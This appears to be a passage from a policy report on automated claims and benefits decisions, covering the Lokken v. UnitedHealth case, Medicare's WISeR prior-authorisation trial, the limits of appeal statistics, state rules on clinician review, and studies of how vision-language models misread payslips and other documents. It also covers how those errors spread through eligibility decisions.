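In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published refusal rates for the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each refused such requests about three times as often as prior authorisation requests in general, and Humana refused them more than 16 times as often.

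According to NFP, an insurance broker, the committee found that wider use of AI-based claims software had contributed to the increase. The timing is consistent with that, because UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review during those years. But insurers had also relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, which probably made the 2020 rate unusually low. The rates are also only indirect evidence for the lawsuit, because they count refused requests, while the Minnesota plaintiffs mainly complain about stays that UnitedHealth approved and then ended early.

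#### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let some of the claims continue, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reported. He dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members and did not deal with them in good faith.

The contract claim rests on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). The court can therefore decide who made the decisions without deciding whether nH Predict is accurate. A ruling for either the patients or UnitedHealth would not establish whether the care was necessary in each case.

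The plaintiffs then asked for internal documents, and UnitedHealth objected in February 2026 (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, 2026). The court ruled on 9 March (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must hand over a broad set of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public will usually see them only if one side files them openly in court.

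In the summer, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts generally do not award damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth said it had not understood their theory of damages well enough to raise the defence sooner. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The court still had to decide whether the plaintiffs may represent everyone in their position.

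### WISeR: AI review in traditional Medicare

Original Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely required approval before treatment. The regional contractors that process its claims review less than 1 percent of them by hand. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicare and Medicaid, changed this for selected treatments on 1 January 2026, when it began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds.

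CMS chose treatments for WISeR that it considers prone to fraud, waste or inappropriate use. It has a strong financial reason to act on skin substitutes, at least. KFF, a US health-policy organisation, reports in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on WISeR treatments and of the growth in that spending, largely because their average price has risen.

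#### What a clinician must do

A technology company reviews the requests in each state. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, a clinician can ask the company for approval before treatment, either directly or through Medicare's regional contractor. Otherwise she can treat the patient and submit the claim, and the company reviews the records before Medicare pays.

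According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a request must include the treatment and diagnosis codes and, as needed, recent visit notes, test or scan results, earlier treatments and the current treatment plan. The companies should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. Software may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a request any number of times and ask to speak with a reviewer. CMS planned to exempt clinicians whose requests consistently meet the criteria.

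After a refusal, the clinician must warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay. If they go ahead with the treatment, Medicare's contractor refuses the claim, and only then can the patient or clinician appeal. A patient who gives up the treatment because they cannot risk the bill has no refused claim to appeal.

#### How the companies earn money

CMS pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save Medicare. Courthouse News reported that the share can reach 20 percent, according to a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed to obtain records of the pilot program. At that rate, a company earns $200 for refusing a $1,000 treatment and nothing for approving it.

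CMS argues that other terms discourage wrongful refusals. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient or clinician wins an appeal, and it pays for reviewing repeated requests. CMS audits decisions, lowers payments for poor quality and can end the contract of a company that makes many inaccurate decisions. But a low quality score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to a CMS guide that EFF obtained, so the company in the example would still receive at least $180. Appeals are also a weak deterrent, because patients who go without treatment cannot bring one. The terms' effectiveness therefore depends mostly on how many decisions CMS audits and whether it removes companies that do badly.

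#### The first months

Between January and March 2026, CMS warned four of the six companies about their performance. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters, which CMS released under EFF's lawsuit:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to clinicians or patients.
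- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of refusals raised questions at CMS.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had not opened its online portal by 5 February, a month after the original deadline.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS went ahead with the launch even though Innovaccer had warned about a month earlier that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready.

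In Ohio, the early complaints were mainly about delays. Clinicians there told CMS that patients were crying in pain while they waited, and one said that some requests had gone unanswered for more than six weeks. According to an April 2026 report from the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who has criticised the trial, the University of Washington's hospitals were waiting 15 to 20 days on average for a response, whether or not a request was urgent, and had almost 100 patients waiting for steroid injections. CMS's own status reports also recorded many late decisions, including one request that had waited 83 days.

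Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the refusals were right, because CMS picked treatments it believed doctors were overusing. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. EFF says little is known about the systems, and the published complaints mostly concern portals, backlogs and missing letters rather than misread records. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages of records in October.

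#### Fewer treatments

The first study of the trial's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues compared electronic health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, before and after the trial began. In the first six months, patients in the trial states had 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and about 20 percent fewer of the other treatments, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* (2026).

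The reduction in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, as expected if clinicians were learning the procedure and the companies were clearing their backlogs. The reduction in the other treatments shrank only from 21 to 18 percent, so these startup problems are a less convincing explanation there.

As a check, the researchers looked at treatments that CMS had planned to include but then left out, and found no significant change. This supports the view that the approval requirement caused the fall. But these are probably the two postponed treatments that, according to KFF, made up less than 1 percent of spending on the original list. If so, the check is fairly weak, because a real change could be hard to detect in such small numbers.

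The drop in use of services may come from refusals, delays and clinicians deciding not to request approval. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary" (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Finding out would require following the patients who went without treatment, or having independent doctors review their records.

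In May 2026, GAO ruled that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. A Senate attempt to repeal the trial failed 46 to 50 in July. A House committee approved a bill to defund it, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Why reversals on appeal do not give the error rate

Few people appeal when an insurer refuses a claim. In 2021, insurers refused more than 49 million claims under plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, and customers appealed about 0.2 percent of those refusals, or roughly 100,000, PBS News Hour reported. Insurers reversed about 41 percent of the refusals that customers appealed. PBS noted that most explanations of refusals are vague. The sums can also be too small to be worth the effort, as with many of the inexpensive tests that PxDx handled.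 Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, according to Rucker and colleagues.

Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, where insurers often refuse care before the patient receives it. In 2023, insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests, according to data they reported to CMS. Patients or clinicians appealed 11.7 percent of these refusals (about 375,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed refusals (about 306,000).

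The 82 percent reversal rate covers only the 375,000 refusals that someone appealed, so it is not the error rate for all 3.2 million. Nobody re-examined the other 2.8 million. The known reversals make up just under 10 percent of all refusals. The appeal data are compatible with any share of wrong refusals from about 10 percent, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to about 98 percent, if every one of them was wrong.

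As in Michigan, people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate probably exceeds the error rate for all refusals. However, some people with good cases are too ill, too old or too poorly informed to challenge the insurer. A reversal also does not always mean the reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent records on appeal that were missing from the original request.

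The Lokken complaint makes the same unsupported inference. It alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent because more than 90 percent of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed, but it also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would produce about two appeals, and even if both succeeded, they would reveal almost nothing about the other 998.

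To measure the error rate, independent clinicians would have to read the records behind a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not, much as VA's auditors did with finished claims. CMS already audits WISeR decisions and could publish the error rate for such a sample, along with the number of refusals it checked.

### Rules that require a clinician to review refusals

Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow more detailed federal rules since January 2024. They must judge medical necessity from the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Before they refuse care as unnecessary, a doctor or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the case. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay, but that they cannot end post-acute care based on the prediction alone and must first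 assess the patient's actual condition. Most of the refusals in the Lokken case came before these rules, and the lawsuit relies on the insurer's contracts instead.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar rules to health insurers that the state regulates. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional, not AI, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. An insurer would breach that condition if it relied solely on a length-of-stay forecast derived from earlier patients.

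Several states followed in 2025. Texas barred reviewers from using automated systems to decide denials, even in part, but still allowed the systems for administrative work. Arizona required a medical director to review each denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland and Nebraska also restricted the use of AI in denials.

A rule that requires only a clinician's signature would do little to prevent another PxDx, since Cigna's doctors signed the refusals. Arizona's requirement of individual review is more useful because it rules out signing in batches. But a doctor who has four minutes for a case and a refusal already on the screen may accept the refusal, a risk that experiments on automation bias have examined. Regulators could check whether the doctor opened the record and how long she spent on it. Insurers may already keep such data, since Cigna's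 documents recorded the average time per claim.

State laws also don't cover many patients. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage, and it largely exempts employer plans from state insurance rules when the employer pays the medical claims itself. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in these plans. Companies such as Cigna administer many of them.

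## What vision-language models get wrong when they read documents

Most of the software in the cases so far read very little. Cigna's program compared two codes, Robodebt's software divided an annual total, and VA's burial system could read a form but not a funeral bill. Agencies are now adding tools that extract information from documents, such as the pay on a payslip. Developers increasingly build these tools on vision-language models (VLMs), whose mistakes can be harder to spot than those of older software.

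### Why a wrong value can look right

If a smudge covers part of the $480 on Dana's payslip, optical character recognition (OCR) may return "$4B0", and a rule that allows only digits in the field will send it to a person.

A vision-language model (VLM) divides the page image into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers. A language model takes these numbers and the instruction and writes the answer one short piece at a time. Each piece depends on the image, the pieces before it and patterns in the model's training text. If the image is unclear, the model can use those patterns to fill in a value that looks normal, such as "$430", which a rule that checks for digits will accept.

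OCR can also turn an 8 into a 3, so VLMs differ from it in degree. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using clear images of Ancient Greek and Arabic text with scrambled letters. An accurate transcription would reproduce the scrambled text exactly. As the scrambling increased to its maximum, the share of wrong characters rose by 11 to 42 percentage points for five VLMs and by 3 to 6 points for two OCR programs. This fits the idea that VLMs "repair" odd text, though the researchers accept that the models may instead be worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences. Either way, VLMs may misread case numbers and rare surnames, which follow few patterns a model could have learned.

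VLMs often make fewer mistakes than OCR programs. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested both on 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. On the median page, the best VLM got 1.7 percent of characters wrong, against 5.7 percent for the best OCR program. But the VLM failed badly on a few pages, so its mean error rate was slightly worse, at 11.2 percent against the OCR program's 10.2 percent.

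The researchers also found mistakes that barely affect these rates. The VLMs corrected some misspelled words and left others alone. They also replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, mostly where the original was clearly legible. Swapping one surname for another changes only a few characters, but at a benefits agency it could link a payslip to the wrong person. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not count them, so their study cannot show how common they are.

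### Mistakes on one payslip

Dana's correct award is $560 a month, based on gross pay of $480 for two weeks. The table shows how different mistakes would change her award.

| Error | What the model does | On Dana's payslip | Effect on her monthly award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reading | Returns a value that the page does not contain or that nobody could read there | A crease hides the gross pay, and the model returns $460 | $43 too high |
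| Dropped or shifted row | Leaves out a line of a table, or attaches its value to another line | The payslip lists $240 for each of two weeks, and the model returns only one of them | $520 too high |
| Wrong field | Puts a correct number under the wrong label | The model returns her net pay of $430 as gross pay | $108 too high |
| Wrong field | As above | The model returns the year-to-date total of $5,760 as two weeks' pay | Refused for too much income |
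| Silent correction | Replaces an odd value with a more usual one | Her employer docked an hour's pay, so the payslip shows 40 hours at $12 but a total of $468. The model returns $480 | $26 too low |
| Missed page | Overlooks a page in a long file | The model overlooks a payslip from a second job, for $200 every two weeks, on page 30 | $433 too high |
| Overconfident score | Gives a wrong reading a high confidence score | The model rates any of these readings 95 out of 100 | Nobody checks the value |

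Simple arithmetic would catch some of these errors. Pay of $5,760 for 40 hours is $144 an hour, which is implausible for a warehouse worker. Checking that hours times rate equals gross pay would also catch the net pay of $430. But this check would miss the silent correction, because the model has made the figures agree.

### Blurred and blank fields

Instructing a model to flag text it cannot read does not reliably work. Gardella and colleagues told VLMs to write a marker wherever text was illegible. On a patch of microfilm with no recoverable text, most of the models they compared wrote plausible words instead. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from language patterns and not from the image. Comparing two models' transcriptions can therefore expose some inventions.

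Models that read clear images about equally well can behave very differently when something is unreadable. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) used 250 charts from scientific papers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100 for describing the clear charts. When the researchers blurred single labels that a reader could not infer from the rest of the chart, GPT-5.2 invented content in 96 percent of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71 percent. In one chart, GPT-5.2 replaced the blurred label "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category the chart did not contain.

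An agency that tests a model only on clean payslips would therefore learn little about how it handles creased ones. The percentages may not apply to payslips, because the test used charts and another AI model did the scoring. OpenAI has also released newer models since then.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested whether models decline questions that a long document cannot answer. They declined in 86 percent of cases when the researchers had hidden pages or masked the relevant figures. They did worse than average when the evidence was still there but degraded or contradictory. They also did worse, at 65 percent, when the document was intact but the question was outside its scope, such as one about a period it did not cover. Models tended to extend the trend in the document to the missing period. A model could make the same mistake if an agency asks it for Dana's June earnings when her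 file contains only April and May.

Blank fields cause a similar problem, because a model filling in a form may put something in every box. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) compared 14 systems on 370 business and government documents, and they identify this as the characteristic error on forms crowded with labels and boxes. They work for LlamaIndex, whose own product ranked first, so that ranking is a vendor's claim. Their examples of other systems' errors are still useful because they show each page beside the output.

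One payment statement from Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, gave a status for each claim, such as approved or denied, but left the status of the individual service lines blank. One commercial product copied the claim's status into the blank field. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, returned the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as the patient's name. Claude Code, a coding agent, read the names and numbers correctly but left out the amounts allowed.

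Training can reduce how often vision-language models invent content. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a test using artificially damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. The researchers trained a small vision-language model with rewards for relying only on what was visible. It scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on answers without invented content, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks.

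### Long files and large tables

Models that read short documents well can lose most of the content of long ones. In the July test by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 score of 88 percent on files of up to ten pages and 28 percent on files of more than 50. Every vision-language model tested scored below 10 percent on tables of more than a thousand rows.

Most of the loss came from records the systems left out rather than misread, which the researchers attribute to limits on how much a model can process in one pass. The omissions are dangerous because a shortened list can look complete. Other failures should be easy for a claims system to detect. For example, Gemini returned nothing when the researchers asked it to fill the 152 fields they had defined for the W-2, the annual US wage statement.

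Coding agents, which are language models that can open a file repeatedly, write small programs and check their own output, had smaller drops in score on long files than the VLMs did. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 90 percent on short files and 88 percent on long ones, while Codex with GPT-5.5 fell from 96 to 79 percent. They cost 16 and 28 cents a page, compared with a cent or less for the VLMs with published prices. An agency with a million pages would pay roughly $160,000 to $280,000 for the agents, or at most $10,000 for those VLMs.

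The answer key for some of the real documents came from values that several AI systems had agreed on. A mistake they all made would count as correct, so the scores on those documents may be somewhat too high.

Better design can also avoid many of the errors on long files. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, used 120 real customer files from OCBC, a Singapore bank, ranging from payslips of one to three pages to audit reports of more than 80. The best-performing VLM got 55 percent of the fields right when given whole files. Accuracy rose to 87 percent when other software first cleaned up the scans, ran OCR and picked out the relevant pages.

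Picking the right pages made the largest difference, and without that step accuracy fell to 63 percent. The models were small enough for the bank to run itself, and larger ones may need less help. Even at 87 percent accuracy, about one field in eight is wrong, and the bank's staff still review every field because regulators require it.

### Handwriting and less common languages

Some systems now read handwriting well. On the handwritten documents in the July test, scores ranged from 47 to 94 percent. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 94, the same as its overall result, and Qwen3.6, a model that anyone can download, scored 92. Claude Code scored 75, 12 points below its overall result. These scores also count files for which a system returned nothing, so a low score does not necessarily mean the system misread the handwriting.

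Training material mattered more than the type of software for less common scripts. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that an OCR program trained on similar books got 3 percent of characters wrong on the median line of printed Arabic books, while the five VLMs got 11 to 21 percent wrong. Tesseract, a widely used OCR program without that training, got 25 percent wrong.

Some failures appeared only in the VLMs, which sometimes inserted Latin letters into Arabic lines or repeated the same text over and over. Gardella and colleagues saw similar repetition, often on pages with long rows of dots, which many forms use to connect a label to an amount. One of their models also tended to read unclear Spanish words as English ones.

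Both studies used historical material, and a modern Arabic birth certificate or Spanish payslip may be easier to read. The closest evidence on modern documents comes from Han and colleagues, who used files in English, Indonesian and Chinese. They found that selecting the relevant pages helped particularly with complex financial statements and documents in languages other than English. A benefits agency would need to test its software in each language its claimants use, because an average across all documents can hide a high error rate for a small group.

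### How the leading models score

Many extraction systems now score above 95 percent on most existing tests, according to *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also from LlamaIndex. In November 2026 they published a much harder test of 100 artificial documents totaling 2,622 pages. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 read 61 of the documents without error, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra read 59. Their average F1 scores were far higher, at 93 and 96 percent, because a document can contain thousands of values and a single mistake rules out a perfect result.

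Every system had difficulty with documents that contain their own rules, and none read more than about 36 percent of them perfectly. Under a note on page 2 of one investment filing, a certain kind of amendment replaces all earlier tables. A system that missed the last such amendment would get 308 of 3,986 values wrong, even if it copied every number accurately from the page. In Dana's case, the equivalent would be a corrected payslip marked as replacing an earlier one. A model that failed to apply the note would return a figure that appears on the earlier payslip but is no longer valid.

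The researchers kept documents that few or none of their trial systems could read perfectly, and included more difficulties than real papers usually have, so the 61 percent is not an error rate for ordinary payslips. They also ran each system only once per document. The result is good evidence that the best models still make mistakes on hard documents, but we can't tell from it how often they would fail in a benefits office.

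*Dr. DocBench* (2026), another difficult test, supports the same conclusion. It asked models to convert expert-level documents, including legal and medical material, into text and tables. GPT-5.5 scored 44 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37. All three are older than the models in the November test.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people would read the same documents. Analysts at OCBC prepared the answer key for the bank's test, but Han and colleagues do not report how often analysts make data-entry mistakes. Clerks also mistype figures and skip pages, so even a model with known errors might be an improvement. An agency could find out by giving the same sample of real payslips to its clerks and its software, and having a second team settle the differences.

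### Confidence in a wrong reading

Confidence scores used to choose which fields staff check should be calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten readings scored 0.9 are right. At a minimum, wrong readings should usually get lower scores than right ones.

VLMs often fail to meet even the lower standard when asked to rate their own answers. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the model that confused the sender and recipient of a payment notice scored its answer 0.988, while another model that named the recipient correctly scored its answer 0.950. The model that returned the print date as the date of issue scored its answer 0.995. Any threshold high enough to send those two errors to staff would also have sent them the correct answer.

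In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested GPT-4o, which got about 27 percent of the fields on real invoices wrong. Kumar compared three ways of spotting the errors without extra software: asking the model to rate itself, looking at the probability it had assigned to each piece of text, and running the extraction five times to see how often the answers agreed. A randomly chosen correct reading scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about seven times in ten. At a threshold of 0.5, the first two methods would have accepted every field, including the wrong ones.

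Kumar had the model read each document in two ways, once by filling in a fixed list of fields and once by listing whatever values it found. The first approach tends to produce invented values for missing fields and the second tends to miss values that do not stand out, so disagreement between them is a useful warning. He combined this disagreement with OCR confidence, the position of each value and the sharpness of the image to score each reading. A correct reading scored higher than an incorrect one 93 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the readings in the highest-scoring group were correct.

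The OCR signals alone worked better than the model's own probabilities, because many errors came from poor print that those probabilities did not reflect. Kumar works for the software company Perfios and tested the method on only 267 fields, so the 99 percent figure needs confirmation on a larger set.

Jin and colleagues' combined score, which also uses evidence from outside the model, would let an agency accept 28 to 68 percent of fields without a human check if it tolerated at most one wrong value in 20.

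These improvements can disappear when the documents change. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Quantiphi, describes a scoring model trained on invoices and other business documents. On similar documents, the model scored the right reading above the wrong one 91 to 94 times in 100. This fell to 61 or 62 on one unfamiliar type of form, not far above chance, and to 78 or 79 on another.

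An agency could run into the same problem when a large employer redesigns its payslips. The agency's software would still produce scores, and the threshold would still determine which fields staff check, but that selection would be much less reliable. Staff might see no sign of this on the screen.

Harikrishnan and colleagues found a partial remedy. After people labelled about 120 fields from the new forms, a modest amount of work for each new form, the scores were again a good indicator of whether the software had found the right place on the page. But the software can find the right place and misread the value, or give the correct value while identifying the wrong place.

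If the software marks where a value came from, reviewers can also compare it with the original in seconds. In the July test, the VLMs and coding agents did not provide locations. Among the products that did, the best scored 85 percent for correct values with the right page, but only 46 percent for correct values with the exact words marked. Without a marked location, a clerk has to search the file and is more tempted to accept the figure on the screen.

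### Forged and AI-made documents

A model can read a forged payslip perfectly and return a false pay figure, so a high accuracy score does not protect against fraud. The November test offers some evidence that people struggle to recognise artificial documents. The researchers used coding agents to write programs that generated the pages, then showed six volunteers a real customer page beside an artificial one and asked which was real. The volunteers chose correctly 38 percent of the time.

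The participants were not experts and could decline to answer, so trained benefits staff might do better. The main signs of forgery were artificial handwriting and missing logos. The researchers left out the logos deliberately, but a forger would copy them. The study did not examine how often claimants submit forged papers or whether software can detect them.

Text placed in a submitted document can also influence a model's answer.

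### What agencies have disclosed

One of the two tools Michigan has described for food assistance is OCR software that enters information from documents such as payslips. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the software avoids human error at the start and lets staff verify the results afterwards. A spokeswoman later told Michigan Advance that the department had used OCR for several years. Since the department calls this tool OCR, the VLM tests above may not apply to it.

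The second tool, the AI case reader, runs on Google's Vertex AI. Because Vertex AI is a platform for building AI applications, knowing its name is not enough to identify the model that reads the cases. Knezek said that staff can review only a small number of cases by hand, whereas the tool can scan every case before payment. He said it is meant to find likely payment errors, but also to target the cases "most likely for fraud". These purposes require different evidence, because a misread payslip can cause a payment error without any dishonesty by the claimant.

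Michigan Advance asked whether the department tells applicants that AI is reviewing their case. The spokeswoman replied, without mentioning AI, that applicants learn that the state may verify their information through data matching and review.

The department gave no error rate for either tool in its answers. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore who represents people on benefits, asked how well the department had tested the case reader. She warned that reviewers need to understand the limits of such systems to avoid deferring to them too much. Michigan cannot answer her question with the federal payment error rate, because that rate leaves out wrongful refusals. It could answer by publishing how often each tool misreads a field, how often it returns a value for a blank or illegible one, and how often staff overrule it.

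Hyperscience says the US Social Security Administration has adopted its document-processing software. The company also sells a version for SNAP and claims this version lowers states' payment error rates. Both are marketing claims, and neither shows how often the software misreads claimants' documents.

VA plans to use AI to gather, organise and prepare medical data that vary in format and quality, according to Thomas. This is harder than reading a payslip, because a veteran's records may combine long files, scans and handwriting. VA's earlier summary tool missed or misreported blood pressure readings, even though its results came from VA's own treatment records. Thomas counted VA's uses of AI but gave no figures for how accurately any of them reads documents.

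## How a single error spreads through a decision system

Even if Michigan or VA published how accurately its software reads each field, we couldn't work out from that rate alone how many people get a wrong decision, because a misread digit may change nothing, make one payment wrong or be copied into another agency's records.

### From one field to a whole file

Suppose software reads 20 fields in each file and gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another no more or less likely, all 20 fields are right in about 82 percent of files (0.99 to the power of 20), and the other 18 percent contain at least one error. At 95 percent accuracy per field, about 64 percent of files contain an error.

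Errors often come in groups, though, because a faint fax can spoil every field on the page. The average in the illustration stays at one wrong field for every five files, but fewer files contain errors. At the extreme, the software reads 99 percent of files perfectly and gets every field wrong in the other 1 percent. Staff would also spot those files more easily than files with a single wrong digit.

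Errors in different fields of the same document can be nearly independent or clustered. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested software that drafts records from handwritten land registers in Bangladesh. The software read the record number correctly on 95.0 percent of pages and the full list of plots on 90.9 percent. If these errors were independent, both would be right on 86.4 percent of pages, and the measured figure was 86.8 percent. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026), a language model extracted about 17 fields from the OCR text of each of 800 receipts. Its errors clustered within receipts, so a sample of fields gave only about as much information as half as many independent fields.

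Many errors do not spread. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes AI software for compiling reviews of medical research, calculates that ten steps at 95 percent accuracy would leave only 60 percent of results correct, but adds that this greatly overstates the problem because people correct some errors and others do not carry forward. If only five of the 20 fields in a benefit claim enter the calculation, about 5 percent of awards are wrong instead of 18 percent. Some errors also make no difference to whether a claimant meets a threshold. If a rule requires 80 hours' work a month, reading 96 hours as 90 changes nothing, while reading 80 as 30 can end someone's cover. The most harmful mistake may be in a field that the calculation does not use. One wrong digit in a case number can put Dana's payslip in a stranger's file and make both decisions wrong.

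Agencies can use a second model to check the first, but the value of the check depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each model misreads 1 percent of fields. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 field in 10,000. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both give the same wrong value on 1 field in 200.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors, so using two of them is less of a safeguard than it seems. However, multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers than a misread payslip.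 On real invoices, Jin and colleagues found that adding a second vision-language model raised the share of fields they could accept without review from about 40 to 49 percent, at a limit of one error in ten.

### Which errors reach a person

Suppose software reads 10,000 fields and gets 100 wrong, and staff have time to check the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores. If the scores are good, perhaps 90 of the 100 errors are among those 1,000, and ten go unchecked. If the scores are no better than chance, the same amount of checking covers only about ten errors, and 90 go unchecked.

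Staff don't catch wrong readings that the model makes with high confidence, because only uncertain readings are sent to them. A model can copy noise from a bad scan and still give it a high probability. Kumar considers an undetected wrong value like this more dangerous than a missing one. A missing value can take the case out of automated processing, but a plausible wrong value goes straight into the calculation.

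The land-records software shows that thresholds can work under favourable conditions. Munim and colleagues used the lowest probability the model gave to any piece of a value and set the threshold at 0.99. About 53 percent of index pages passed, and only 19 of those 2,702 pages contained an error. The threshold sent 97 percent of all faulty pages to full review. Using only the probability of the first piece of each value worked hardly better than chance, because the misread digit is often a later one.

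The model was trained on about 41,000 pages of the same kind of register, and a person still glances at every page that passes. In 5 of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99 percent of the passing pages were correct, so Munim and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold and an audit whenever the software is used in a new village.

The threshold itself can be set badly. Gurram used the usual method of picking the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted fields under a limit, here a loose 10 percent, on a set of sample receipts. On other receipts, the error rate averaged 10.5 percent and exceeded the limit in half of the trials. With a more elaborate score built from the same fields used to set the threshold, it exceeded the limit in 95 percent of trials. When people checked the fields accepted under a corrected procedure, they found only 1.3 percent wrong, partly because the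 automatic marking had counted some correct values as errors.

One threshold for every field is also a poor choice, as Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, shows with a short formula. Reviewing a field is worthwhile if the chance that the reading is right is below

1 − r − c/L

where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss that an error causes. Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves an error 2 percent of the time. If a wrong reading would cost Dana her $560, staff should check any reading that is less than 97 percent likely to be right. If a wrong reading costs $20, the cut-off falls to 73 percent.

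The formula requires an accurate probability, so an overconfident score makes its result unreliable. The result also depends on whose losses the agency counts. If the agency counts only its own money, a wrongful refusal costs it nothing, so preventing one is never worth the $5.

### False alarms

Checks for overpayment produce many false alarms because most claims are correct. If 2 percent of 10,000 claims are overpaid, and a check gives the right answer for 95 percent of overpaid claims and 95 percent of correct ones, it will flag 190 overpaid claims and 490 correct ones.

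| Claims | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Correct | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

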